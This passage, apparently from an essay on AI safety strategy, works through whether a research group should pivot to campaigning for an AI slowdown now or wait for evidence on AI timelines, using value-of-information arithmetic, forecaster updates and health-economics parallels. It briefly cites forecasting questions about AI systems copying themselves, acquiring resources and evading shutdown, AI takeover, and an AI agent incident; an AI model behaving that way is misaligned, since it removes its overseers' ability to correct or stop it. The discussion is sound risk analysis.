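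Still, the group can estimate how much such surprises are worth. It can list comparable choices that it and similar organizations have faced, and count how often a surprise, arriving within a wait of the same length, would have changed the choice. The count excludes alarming events that changed no plans, and news that the group could have learned from public sources. METR's assessment surprised many people, but not Mowshowitz, who points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup six weeks earlier. The most dramatic events are not always the most informative. Cotra considers the assessment, which was planned work by a known producer, a much bigger update than the Hugging Face attack, an AI agent incident that also involved OpenAI.

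Suppose the count suggests that one wait in ten brings a surprise that would change the choice. The director in the example puts short timelines at 0.5 and leans towards pivoting, so only news pointing to long timelines can reverse the decision. If a surprise lowered the probability to 0.2, staying would be worth 8.4 and pivoting 5.6, a difference of 2.8 points. A one-in-ten chance of such a surprise is therefore worth 0.28 points, before subtracting whatever the group loses by waiting. The count will be rough, because even if the true rate were one in four, a group that looked at ten past choices would find no reversals about 6% of the time.

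Even 0.28 is too high if the group could go back after pivoting, because it would learn of the surprise whether or not it had pivoted. If it would lose 1 point by returning to the research, a group that had pivoted would get 7.4 after the surprise, compared with 8.4 if it had waited. At one chance in ten, that difference makes waiting worth only 0.1. The full 0.28 applies only if going back is impossible or would lose the group at least 2.8 points. If the surprise instead pointed to short timelines, a group that had already pivoted would be better placed, because its new staff and contacts would already be at work.

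## Estimating whether the evidence comes in time

If METR keeps to its past timing, its next review of Anthropic will come out in May 2027. That is early enough only if a pivot would still be useful then. A pivot would stop being useful some time before the AI that worries the group arrives, because a campaign to slow frontier development needs months of work and has to succeed before that AI is built.

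The decision window is the period in which a pivot can still affect the outcome. The lead time is the time between deciding to pivot and the new work having an effect. Suppose AI that can replace top researchers will arrive in December 2027, and a slowdown that begins after September will make no difference. If the group's lead time is four months, the director has to decide by the end of May. A review published in June would come too late, even though the AI would still be six months away.

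### Two uncertain dates

The group doesn't know when the evidence will arrive or when the window will close, so it needs to estimate the probability that the evidence comes in time. In the simplest model, each event has its own constant chance of happening in any month, provided it hasn't happened already. Such waiting times are exponentially distributed. Let D be the average time until the window closes, E the average time until the evidence arrives, and L the lead time.

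The evidence has to arrive before the window closes. In any short period, the chance of its arriving is proportional to 1/E and the chance of the window closing is proportional to 1/D. The probability that the evidence comes first is therefore (1/E) / (1/E + 1/D), which simplifies to D/(D + E). The window then has to stay open for another L months, which has probability exp(−L/D) however long the evidence took. Multiplying the two gives the in-time probability:

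q = exp(−L/D) × D/(D + E)

With D at 12 months, E at 6 and no lead time, q is 0.67. A lead time of four months lowers q to 0.48, slightly worse than even. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the evidence would come in time, because six months plus four is less than twelve.

This table gives q for other windows and lead times, with E still at 6 months:

| Average time to closing | No lead time | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
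|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 12 months | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 24 months | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A group that knows one of the dates should use it. If the evidence will arrive in exactly six months, q is exp(−10/12), or 0.43. If the window will close in exactly twelve months and only the evidence's arrival date is uncertain, q is 0.74. Most of the risk in the example therefore comes from not knowing when the window will close.

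If six months pass without evidence and the window is still open, the formula gives the same 0.48 as at the start. But the window had only a 61% chance of staying open that long. The group should therefore judge its whole plan, including any extensions of the wait, by the odds on the first day.

### What the formula leaves out

In the example, the window closes only if timelines are short. If they are long, the group will have years in which to pivot, and the evidence will almost certainly come in time. D must therefore be the average for short timelines alone. Suppose the window would last 12 months on average under short timelines and ten years under long ones. A director who thought both equally likely might average them to get 66 months, which would raise q to 0.86. But q would be that high only because the average includes a future in which the group doesn't need to pivot. If timelines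 are short, the group is still more likely than not to get the evidence too late.

The formula also assumes that the two dates are independent. Suppose Anthropic announced that AI was now doing all of its research. The announcement would settle the director's question about timelines, but it might also mean that the window had closed. If a share f of the possible evidence consists of such events, only the rest can help, and the group can replace E in the formula with E/(1 − f), the average number of months the useful evidence takes to arrive. If f is a third, the useful evidence takes nine months and q falls from 0.48 to 0.41. If f is a half, it takes twelve months and q falls to 0.36. The share is probably larger for dramatic evidence, such as a catastrophe or a company's announcement of full automation, than for a scheduled review, which is a reason to prefer the review even if it would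 be less convincing.

The dates can also be linked more loosely, because faster AI progress would bring both informative results and the end of the window forward. Suppose D and E are equally likely to be 18 and 9 months (slow progress) or 6 and 3 months (fast progress). The evidence comes first two times in three in both cases. But faster AI progress doesn't make boards and funders decide faster, so the lead time remains four months. As a result, q is 0.53 in the slow case and 0.34 in the fast case, for an average of 0.44.

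### How long the window might be

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) argues that the median arrival date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be early 2028 if nobody slows development. He expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically during 2027. In a substantial share of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during that acceleration, he argues, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive slowing within 6 to 12 months of November 2026.

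Jurkovic concludes that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to work soon enough. He recommends three alternatives, all aimed at slowing or pausing development within the same 6 to 12 months. People could press AI companies to act without waiting for governments, or lobby California for a law or an executive order. If an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens in the next six months, they could lobby the federal government to respond with a slowdown.

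Jurkovic's range, counted from the date of his post, runs from mid-May to mid-November 2027. With a four-month lead time, the example group would have to decide between mid-January and mid-July. If METR's review came out in mid-May, it would be useful only if the window stayed open until at least mid-September, two-thirds of the way through Jurkovic's range.

He applies his range to only some of the possible futures, so it is not an estimate of D. If the group treated its midpoint, nine months, as the median time to closing, D would be about 13 months, because the average of an exponential distribution is 1.44 times its median. The 12 months in the example is therefore a reasonable but imprecise reading of his view.

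Such estimates can also change quickly. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), Jurkovic expected AI to be able to do 95% of remote work by about 2027. In February 2026 he added a note to the post moving his median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish and AI progress had affected the world less than he expected. In November he moved it back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. A group using those dates for D, with E and L from the example, would have calculated a q of about 0.8 in February and 0.5 in November.

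Other people give similar figures. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The AI Futures Project's forecasts could also be used to estimate D. But all of them were reacting to the METR assessment, so their agreement is weaker support for a short window than agreement based on separate evidence would be.

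Some forecasters are much less worried about the next few years. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself through a long feedback loop in software, without needing more computing power. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who was interviewed with him, thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027.

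Erdil thinks a rapid takeoff is unlikely, which is a reason to lower the probability of short timelines. His view provides little help in estimating how long the group would have if he turned out to be wrong. A director persuaded by Erdil should therefore change p but not D.

The group would need a different argument to expect a longer window under short timelines, for example that companies or governments will slow the final stages. Lifland estimates the effect of one such measure, a waiting period between developing a model and using it for AI research. He projects that a period of 60 to 90 days, if companies adopted it in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day period that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. If the window lengthened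 by the same amounts, q would rise from 0.48 to 0.53 with the longer period and to 0.49 with the shorter one. Both estimates are very uncertain, but neither gives the group reason to count on much more time.

People also argue that a pause would be more useful later. *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists several of their reasons and finds them questionable. One is that researchers would have more advanced AI to help with safety work during a later pause. Another is that the world may be willing to pause only once, for a few months, and should save that opportunity. Even if these reasons are good, they only show that a later pause would be worth more, not that it would still be possible. Waiting for the last moment is dangerous when nobody knows when that is. In the exponential model, a campaign that takes effect at the average closing date has only a 37% chance of being in time.

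Slow work can still be valuable. A five-year project would almost never finish under short timelines, where the window averages 12 months, but it would finish under long ones. If the two are equally likely, the project keeps about half its value. A six-month project keeps about 80%, since it has a 61% chance of finishing in time even under short timelines. The five-year project is therefore the better choice if it would do more than about 1.6 times as much good when finished.

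Jurkovic would dispute that comparison. He argued in a 2024 post that the only work that matters is work that has to be done before such AI arrives, since the AI can do the rest, though he accepted that some bets on long timelines exist. How far to discount slow work is a question about payoffs, and the example group answered it by giving its research 10 points under long timelines. Jurkovic's recommendations also leave a place for such groups, because he wants some people to keep working on alignment in case superintelligence does come soon.

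### How long a pivot takes

The four-month lead time in the example allows three months for moving staff and money, as the group promised in its statement of options, and one month for the campaign to have an effect. The campaign seems likely to need more than a month.

New staff may take much longer to find. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), training and research programmes in the field run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. By October 2026, many of the coming winter's programmes had already closed to applications. A group that recruits from these programmes and misses one intake could wait six months or a year for the next.

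Raising money can add further delay. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026), who used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy and founded Humans in Control, warns that moving money takes time and turning it into results takes more. Gates also thinks the window for slowing AI is probably short. A group that needs a new grant before it can hire faces both delays, whereas one that can pay for the campaign from its reserves can start hiring at once.

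Legislation is slower still. SB 53, California's law on transparency at frontier AI companies, was introduced in January 2025, signed by the governor almost nine months later, and came into force the following January. If the group's campaign depended on a law that took twelve months, q would be 0.25, about half its value with a four-month lead time. An executive order or a company's own decision could come sooner, so the lead time depends heavily on what the group is campaigning for.

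A government that agreed to act might still be unable to do so immediately. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. If the campaign needs those tools to succeed, its lead time includes the time needed to finish them.

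General averages are unlikely to help much. Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 papers that measured how long health research takes to affect practice. Few were comparable, because they measured different things from different starting points, and the reviewers judged the results to be of limited use to people making research decisions. An AI safety group would do better to look at its own last few hires, grants and campaigns. For each, it should measure the time from the decision to the first effect outside the organization, not to the announcement of a campaign or the signing of a contract.

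### Trials that report too late

Health economists have studied the same problem, because people keep falling ill while a trial is running. They used to value a trial by multiplying its value per patient by the number of patients expected over some period, leaving out only those who took part. Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient*, showed that this overstates a trial's value, because it counts people who are treated outside the trial before the results arrive and so can't benefit from them. If 1,000 people a year develop a condition and a treatment will be relevant for ten years, results that arrive after four years can help at most 6,000 of the 10,000.

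Shortening the period in which a trial's results would matter can greatly reduce the trial's value. *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss* puts the maximum value of a further trial at between £37 million and £170 million. Cutting the period to two years reduced this to between £8 million and £36 million.

Analysts often choose that period arbitrarily. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, note that it stands in for future changes in treatments, prices and knowledge. When they modelled those changes directly, the value of resolving all the uncertainty in a decision could rise or fall over time, but the value of what current research could measure tended to fall. Similarly, the AI safety group may be just as uncertain about timelines next year, while a measurement of today's models becomes less and less informative.

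*Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information* (Hall, Edlin and colleagues, 2012) treats the date of the result as uncertain too. Its example is a hypothetical trial of the drug bevacizumab in 2,000 breast cancer patients, which can't produce its main result until 388 of them have relapsed or died. The better the drugs work, the longer that takes. The result might not come within the drug's useful life, and the trial's value would then be negative, because the health service would have paid for research that helped nobody choose a treatment.

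Eckermann and Willan (2008) also compared waiting for a trial with adopting the treatment immediately. If adoption is irreversible, waiting is better only when the trial's value exceeds its full cost, including the benefit patients miss while waiting. If doctors can later withdraw the treatment, adopting it while running the trial may be best, although the cost of reversing the decision makes the trial's result less valuable. The same applies to an AI safety group that could return to its research after pivoting.

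Allowing for time also favours smaller trials, which are less precise but usually finish sooner. The AI safety group can make the same trade-off when it chooses which evidence to wait for. With a 12-month window and a four-month lead time, q is 0.57 for evidence that takes three months on average and 0.36 for evidence that takes twelve. If timelines are short, a quick test that detects this 60% of the time would give the group a timely warning in about 34% of cases. The slower test would have to detect short timelines 96% of the time to do as well. The quick test may also raise more false alarms when timelines are long, so the group has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary pivot against the months saved by the quicker test.

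## Asking whether any likely result would change the choice

Evidence that arrives in time is still worth nothing to a group that would make the same choice whatever the result. The director can check for this in advance:

1. List the possible results, including an inconclusive one.
2. Estimate how probable each result would be if timelines were short, and how probable if they were long.
3. Work out what probability of short timelines the director would hold after each result.
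4. Compare each of these beliefs with the break-even belief, which is about 0.45 in the example.

The evidence has value only if some possible result would move the belief across 0.45. Each such result adds its probability multiplied by the gain from changing course.

The second step depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable a result is under one view than under the other. It is easy to get wrong because people tend to judge a result by how impressive it is. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) sorted the year's evidence by likelihood ratio. He was impressed that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months, but he had expected it, so it didn't change his forecast. He couldn't decide what to make of an OpenAI model that had disproved a famous conjecture in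 geometry, because OpenAI hadn't said how much computing power it had spent on open problems to get this one success. A success after thousands of attempts means something different from a success after a handful.

The director can check the third step, because the beliefs expected after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average out to today's belief. If every result on the list would make the director more confident of short timelines, either the estimates are wrong or the director should already be more confident.

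### A strong signal and a weak one

Suppose the director, who gives short timelines a probability of 0.5, can see the result of a test immediately and for free. The test shows either fast or slow progress. In the strong version of the test, a fast result has a probability of 0.8 if timelines are short and 0.3 if they are long. In the weak version, those probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50.

| Signal | Result | Chance of this result | Belief afterwards | Better choice |
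|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Fast | 0.55 | 0.73 | Pivot |
| Strong | Slow | 0.45 | 0.22 | Stay |
| Weak | Fast | 0.525 | 0.52 | Pivot |
| Weak | Slow | 0.475 | 0.47 | Pivot |

The first belief is the chance that timelines are short and the result is fast (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40) divided by the total chance of a fast result (0.40 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55). The other beliefs are calculated the same way.

Without the strong signal, the group would pivot. After a slow result, staying is worth 8.22 points and pivoting 5.67, so staying instead of pivoting gains 2.56 points. A slow result occurs 45% of the time, which makes the signal worth 1.15 points. Perfect information would be worth 2.5 points, because half the time it would reveal long timelines, in which case staying would be 5 points better than pivoting.

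The weak signal is worth nothing because the group pivots whichever result it gets, even though either result would shift the director's belief. Several weak signals together can have some value. If the director saw two independent ones and both were slow, their belief would fall to just under 0.45 and the group would stay. But staying would then be better than pivoting by less than a tenth of a point, so the pair is worth only about 0.02.

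METR's next estimate, the evidence that the group named earlier, may be high, low or inconclusive. Suppose the probabilities of these results are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 if timelines are short, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 if they are long. An inconclusive estimate, which has a probability of 0.5, would leave the director's belief in short timelines at 0.5, which still favours pivoting. A low estimate, which has a probability of 0.25, would cut that belief to 0.2 and make staying 2.8 points better than pivoting. The estimate is therefore worth 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.70 points to the group, if it is free and immediate.

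All these values depend on where the director starts. To reverse a decision to pivot, a result must be more probable under long timelines than under short ones by a factor of at least

p/(1 − p) × G/L

where p is the director's present belief, and G and L are the gain and loss from the break-even formula (6 and 5 in the example). At 0.5 the factor is 1.2. At 0.7 it is 2.8, and at 0.9 it is 10.8. The strong signal's slow result is 3.5 times as probable under long timelines, so it can stop a director at 0.7 from pivoting but not one at 0.9. The strong signal can change the choice only of someone who starts between about 0.24 and 0.74. For the weak signal the range is 0.43 to 0.48.

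### Waiting for confirmation

In the example, a fast result from the strong signal raises the advantage of pivoting from 0.5 points to 3. The director would feel much better about pivoting but would have pivoted anyway, so the fast result adds nothing to the signal's value. When the pivot already looks better, only evidence for long timelines can change the choice. A group that leans towards pivoting and says it is waiting "until we're sure timelines are short" is therefore waiting for a result that can't change its choice. It should ask what evidence would convince it that timelines are long, and how likely it is to find that evidence.

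The payoffs already include the harm of a mistaken pivot, so a pivot doesn't need a higher standard of proof than carrying on, even if leaders consider it drastic. Refusing to pivot below a probability of 0.9 makes sense only if pivoting wrongly would lose nine times as much as pivoting rightly would gain. In the example, a wrong pivot loses 5 and a right one gains 6. A director who thinks the ratio is closer to nine to one should change the payoffs in the table, so that others can see the judgment and argue with it.

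Confirmation can matter if somebody else has to agree, as the board must in the example. If the board gives short timelines a probability of 0.4, it leans towards staying, and a fast result would raise that probability to 0.64 and change its mind. Using the board's probability, the strong signal is worth about 1.02, all of it from the fast result. In that case the board is the one waiting for evidence, and the director should ask it which results would be persuasive. Confirmation could also matter if it would change the size of the pivot, for example from half the staff to all of them. The group should then list the larger and smaller pivots as separate options, each with its own payoffs.

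### How far people expect evidence to move them

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Half were "concerned" experts and half were skeptics, including nine superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned experts and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. Many of those who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

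The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. In the institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write that the best one was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For the middle pair on this question, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, learning the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap. A yes would widen the gap, because the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the skeptic would hardly move. The expected narrowing comes from a no, which both thought more likely and which would lower the concerned participant to 19.4%.

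The answers to six other questions would not change the median person's view at all in either group. These questions included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

The skeptics could hardly have expected large changes. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone whose probability is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%, because the average of their possible later beliefs would then exceed their present one. For the same reason, a group that is nearly certain of either short or long timelines should expect most evidence to barely change its view.

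Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but one appears to have resolved early. Participants estimated the chance that AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median was 10% among the concerned and 20% among the skeptics. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and its proof with AI in November 2026 seems to meet the condition, although a panel of experts has to make the ruling. The median concerned participant had expected to put the risk at 20% if this happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the median skeptic at 0.12% and 0.10%. So by their own account, an event that both groups thought unlikely should barely change their view of the risk. They weren't asked about timelines, where they might well have given larger changes.

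More questions have resolved from an earlier tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people in 2022. The AI experts were much more worried about extinction than the superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Waiting for these scores would therefore not have shown which group to trust about 2100.

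In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find more informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimate of the chance of extinction, and turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a shortlist alongside the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But the best provided only 3.55% of the information that the forecasters would get from knowing whether extinction would happen. That question was whether AI systems would, for example, stop large numbers of people from voting or using their money. Most of its score came from one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of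 the chance of extinction a hundredfold if it happened.

The researchers also asked colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to predict which questions they would find informative. For the 2030 questions, the predictions correlated strongly and negatively with the experts' own ratings. A question picked at random from the bottom half came second. Only four or five experts rated each of these questions, so the correlation may be due to chance. Still, staff who want to know what would change the director's mind should ask the director rather than rely on colleagues' predictions.

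Both studies define the value of information as the expected change in a person's belief. The test for a deferral needs the expected improvement in a decision, which doesn't depend only on how far the belief moves. If the director started at 0.9, a slow result from the strong signal would lower the belief to 0.72, but the group would still pivot. If the director started at 0.47, a slow result from the weak signal would lower the belief only to 0.44, yet staying would become the better choice. One of the skeptics in the 2023 study argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If so, closing the gap between the two groups would not change what governments ought to do.

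The 5% figure therefore can't show that waiting is useless in a particular case, but it does give colleagues who disagree deeply a reason to doubt that one result will lead them to agree.

### The AI Futures Project's year

The studies asked people to predict how they would react to evidence. The AI Futures Project's updates for 2026 record how forecasters did react. Until the autumn, the project mainly forecast the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two of its forecasters gave these median dates:

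| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the large shift in April. New models had stayed on the faster trend in METR's time horizons, so the forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

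By August, the dates had moved about half a year closer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described this as a small change. They were more interested in two new forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI revenue. Both gave dates similar to those from time horizons, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But all three methods estimated the same quantity in the same model, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake elsewhere in that model.

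After METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. That is close to what "short timelines" means in the example.

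The same assessment could change one director's decision and be worthless to another. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. A director who took that as a rough guide would have put the probability near 0.5 and already been leaning towards the pivot, so the November result would only have confirmed it. Lifland didn't expect even an Automated Coder until 2030. A director who followed him would probably have started well below 0.45, and would have changed course in November.

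That second director would have had trouble anticipating this. If a result has a 4% chance and would make pivoting 6 points better than staying (the most the table allows), it adds only 0.24 to the value of waiting. One surprise doesn't prove that 4% was too low, but the forecasters themselves looked for what was wrong with their model and reached no firm conclusion. It would be prudent to give more weight to results that are nearly impossible according to a model. At 10%, the same result would have added up to 0.6.

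Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date. Their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. Extrapolating from AI company staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The difference matters a lot to someone planning a campaign month by month. But both dates are within two years of the assessment, so a director deciding only whether timelines are short wouldn't need to wait for the forecasters to resolve the difference.

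### Misleading results and reversals

Even the strong signal is wrong fairly often. If timelines are short, it gives a slow result one time in five, and the group stays when it should have pivoted. This has a probability of 0.1 and loses the group 6 points. A slow result when timelines are long has a probability of 0.35 and gains 5 points. The average gain is 1.75 − 0.60, or 1.15, as before. The calculation therefore already allows for misleading evidence, as long as the group is honest about how often the signal fails.

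The test doesn't account for a group that keeps looking until it finds the result it wants. Suppose timelines are short and the group gets four independent results from the strong signal in a year. There is a 59% chance that at least one will be slow. If the group treats any slow result as a reason to stay with its current strategy, and any fast one as a reason to keep watching, it will probably end up staying. If it counted all four, three fast results and one slow one would raise the director's belief that timelines are short from 0.5 to 0.84.

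People can also misjudge whether a result should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants considered what they would think if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, their median estimate of the risk to humanity rose to 37% if this happened. In a version that took about an hour, it fell to 17%. The disasters would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting. The experts in the conditional-trees study, many of whom had also taken part in the earlier one, thought extinction would be more likely after AI deprived people of votes or money. When a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute researchers replied that the sample was very small and that this kind of event might not provoke a useful reaction. A group that plans to react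 to a catastrophe should think at length about what it would conclude from one.

The interpretation of a sound result can change. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that more than half of the previous year's capability gains might have come from letting models use more computing power on each question. That was a reason to expect slower progress, because the cost would keep rising. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later found that on METR's tasks the cost of using AI had stayed around 3% of the cost of a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Wiblin partly withdrew his argument. By July he counted five developments that brought advanced AI closer and one that put it further off, AI's continuing failure at messy real-world work such as running a shop. His own forecast had moved about a year earlier.

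Opinions can change even faster. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, Karpathy wrote that they were transforming his profession. An organization that had changed strategy each time opinion shifted would have exhausted its staff. But frequent reversals aren't in themselves a reason to wait. If the director expects to be less worried next year, today's belief should already reflect that. If the next change is equally likely to go either way, its direction gives no reason to favour staying with the current strategy.

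In February, Jurkovic moved his median date two years later. While he held that view, he commented on his post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that he no longer endorsed its timelines but that its recommendations held up, including working somewhere with real influence over AI and getting on with plans sooner. The two extra years had not changed his advice, so the evidence for them had no value for that purpose. In November he moved the date back to almost where it had been in the original post, but this time his advice changed, and he urged most nontechnical people to work on slowing development. The date was then one year away, down from three in 2024.

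His February change and Kokotajlo's in April also moved in opposite directions, one later and the other earlier, but the two were forecasting different things. Jurkovic's milestone covers nearly all remote work, not just programming. He thinks the definition hardly matters, because once AI automates its own research it will soon meet all the other definitions. Wiblin is less sure, because coding is only one part of AI research and other parts could lag by many years. In that case, an early Automated Coder would be weak evidence for short timelines.

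The example group can avoid part of this problem by asking forecasters for the probability that its own milestone will occur within two years, which a median date doesn't provide. Lifland and colleagues published wider ranges in August. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

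## Deciding whether to wait, pivot now or prepare

If the strong signal arrived today and took no resources to obtain, it would raise the value of the example group's choice by 1.15 points, from 6.5 to 7.65. But the group has to wait for the signal, and waiting may cancel the whole gain. To find out, the director needs two more assumptions. If timelines are short, a pivot made after the evidence arrives is worth 7 points instead of 8, even when it takes effect before the window closes, because the campaign has had less time to work. If timelines are long, the evidence always comes in time and a late pivot is worth the same 5 points as an early one.

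### What waiting is worth

A group that waits carries on with its research, pivots if the result is fast and stays if it is slow. Its score depends on which timeline is true and on whether the evidence beats the closing of the window:

- Short timelines, evidence in time (probability q): the result is fast 80% of the time and the group scores 7. Otherwise it stays and scores 2. The average is 6.
- Short timelines, evidence too late (probability 1 − q): the group scores 2, because a pivot at that point does no more good than staying.
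- Long timelines: the result is wrongly fast 30% of the time and the group scores 5. Otherwise it stays and scores 10. The average is 8.5.

Under short timelines the group therefore expects 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q. At even odds:

Value of waiting = ½ × (2 + 4q) + ½ × 8.5 = 5.25 + 2q

Pivoting now is worth 6.5, so waiting is better only if q is above 0.625. A group with no lead time has a q of 0.67, so waiting is worth 6.58 and it should wait. A group that needs four months to pivot has a q of 0.48, so waiting is worth 6.21 and it should pivot now. The groups have the same beliefs and payoffs and expect the same evidence, so the difference in lead time alone changes the decision.

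Most of the loss from waiting comes from the chance of missing the window. If the evidence were certain to come in time (q = 1), waiting would be worth 7.25, only 0.40 less than having the signal today. Each drop of ten percentage points in q lowers the value of waiting by another 0.2.

If q is low enough, the group shouldn't pivot even after a fast result. A late pivot gains 5 points under short timelines (7 instead of 2) and loses 5 under long ones, so the director would need to put the probability of short timelines at 0.5 or more, compared with 0.45 for a pivot today. A fast result received today would raise the director's probability to 0.73. But a result that arrives while the window is still open is also evidence of long timelines, because results always arrive in time under long timelines but do so only with probability q under short ones. The probability that timelines are short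 and a fast result arrives in time is 0.5 × 0.8 × q, or 0.4q. The probability that timelines are long and the result is fast is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. When q is below 0.375, the first probability is smaller than the second, so the group would stay whatever it learned, and waiting has an expected value of 6 points, the same as never pivoting. The threshold is the same if the group can't tell whether the window has closed, since it then risks pivoting for nothing.

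Economists have found that long lead times can reverse the usual advice about uncertainty. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) studied firms whose projects take time to complete. When the delay is short, more uncertainty makes them invest less, as in the factory example. When the delay is long enough, some additional uncertainty makes them invest more, and longer delays widen the range of uncertainty over which this happens.

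### Preparing during the wait

The group's third choice is to keep doing research and use the wait to shorten its lead time. It could ask the board to approve in advance a pivot conditional on a fast result, get its funders' permission to move their money, line up a campaign director who can start at short notice, and draft the campaign. If these steps removed all four months of lead time, q would rise from 0.48 to 0.67 and waiting would be worth 6.58 instead of 6.21.

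Preparation then adds 0.38 points to the value of waiting, but the group should give up no more than 0.08 points for it, because without preparation it would pivot now and get 6.5.

Suppose preparing takes a tenth of the staff's time for four months. If timelines are long, the group loses a third of one percent of a ten-year programme worth 10 points, or about 0.03 points. If timelines are short, the research may have only a year of usefulness left, so the group loses about 3.3% of 2 points, or 0.07. The average loss is 0.05 points, which is just small enough to justify preparing.

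The 0.08 also assumes that the group is ready before the evidence arrives. If the group starts today, needs four months, and might get the evidence at any time, q reaches only 0.59 and waiting is worth 6.44, less than the 6.5 for pivoting now. If the evidence is instead due on a fixed date five months away, the group finishes preparing a month early, q is 0.66, and waiting is worth 6.57, or 6.52 after a deduction for preparation. That is so close to 6.5 that the director could reasonably choose either.

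*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) makes the same two comparisons for companies adopting AI. A firm can deploy a system now, wait for better models, or run a pilot, which brings in no revenue but teaches the firm skills that make a later deployment more profitable. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills is greater than the pilot's cost, but the firm should run it only if it also beats deploying now. In one illustrative case, a system built today would capture only 20% of later improvements in AI. The pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying now −0.098, so the firm should run the pilot. If the system would capture 80%, deploying now is worth 0.358 and the firm should deploy, even though the pilot's advantage over waiting is unchanged.

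The parallel is limited because Tewari's firm can always deploy next year. Faster AI progress can therefore make the firm more willing to wait, but it leaves the safety group less time to change strategy.

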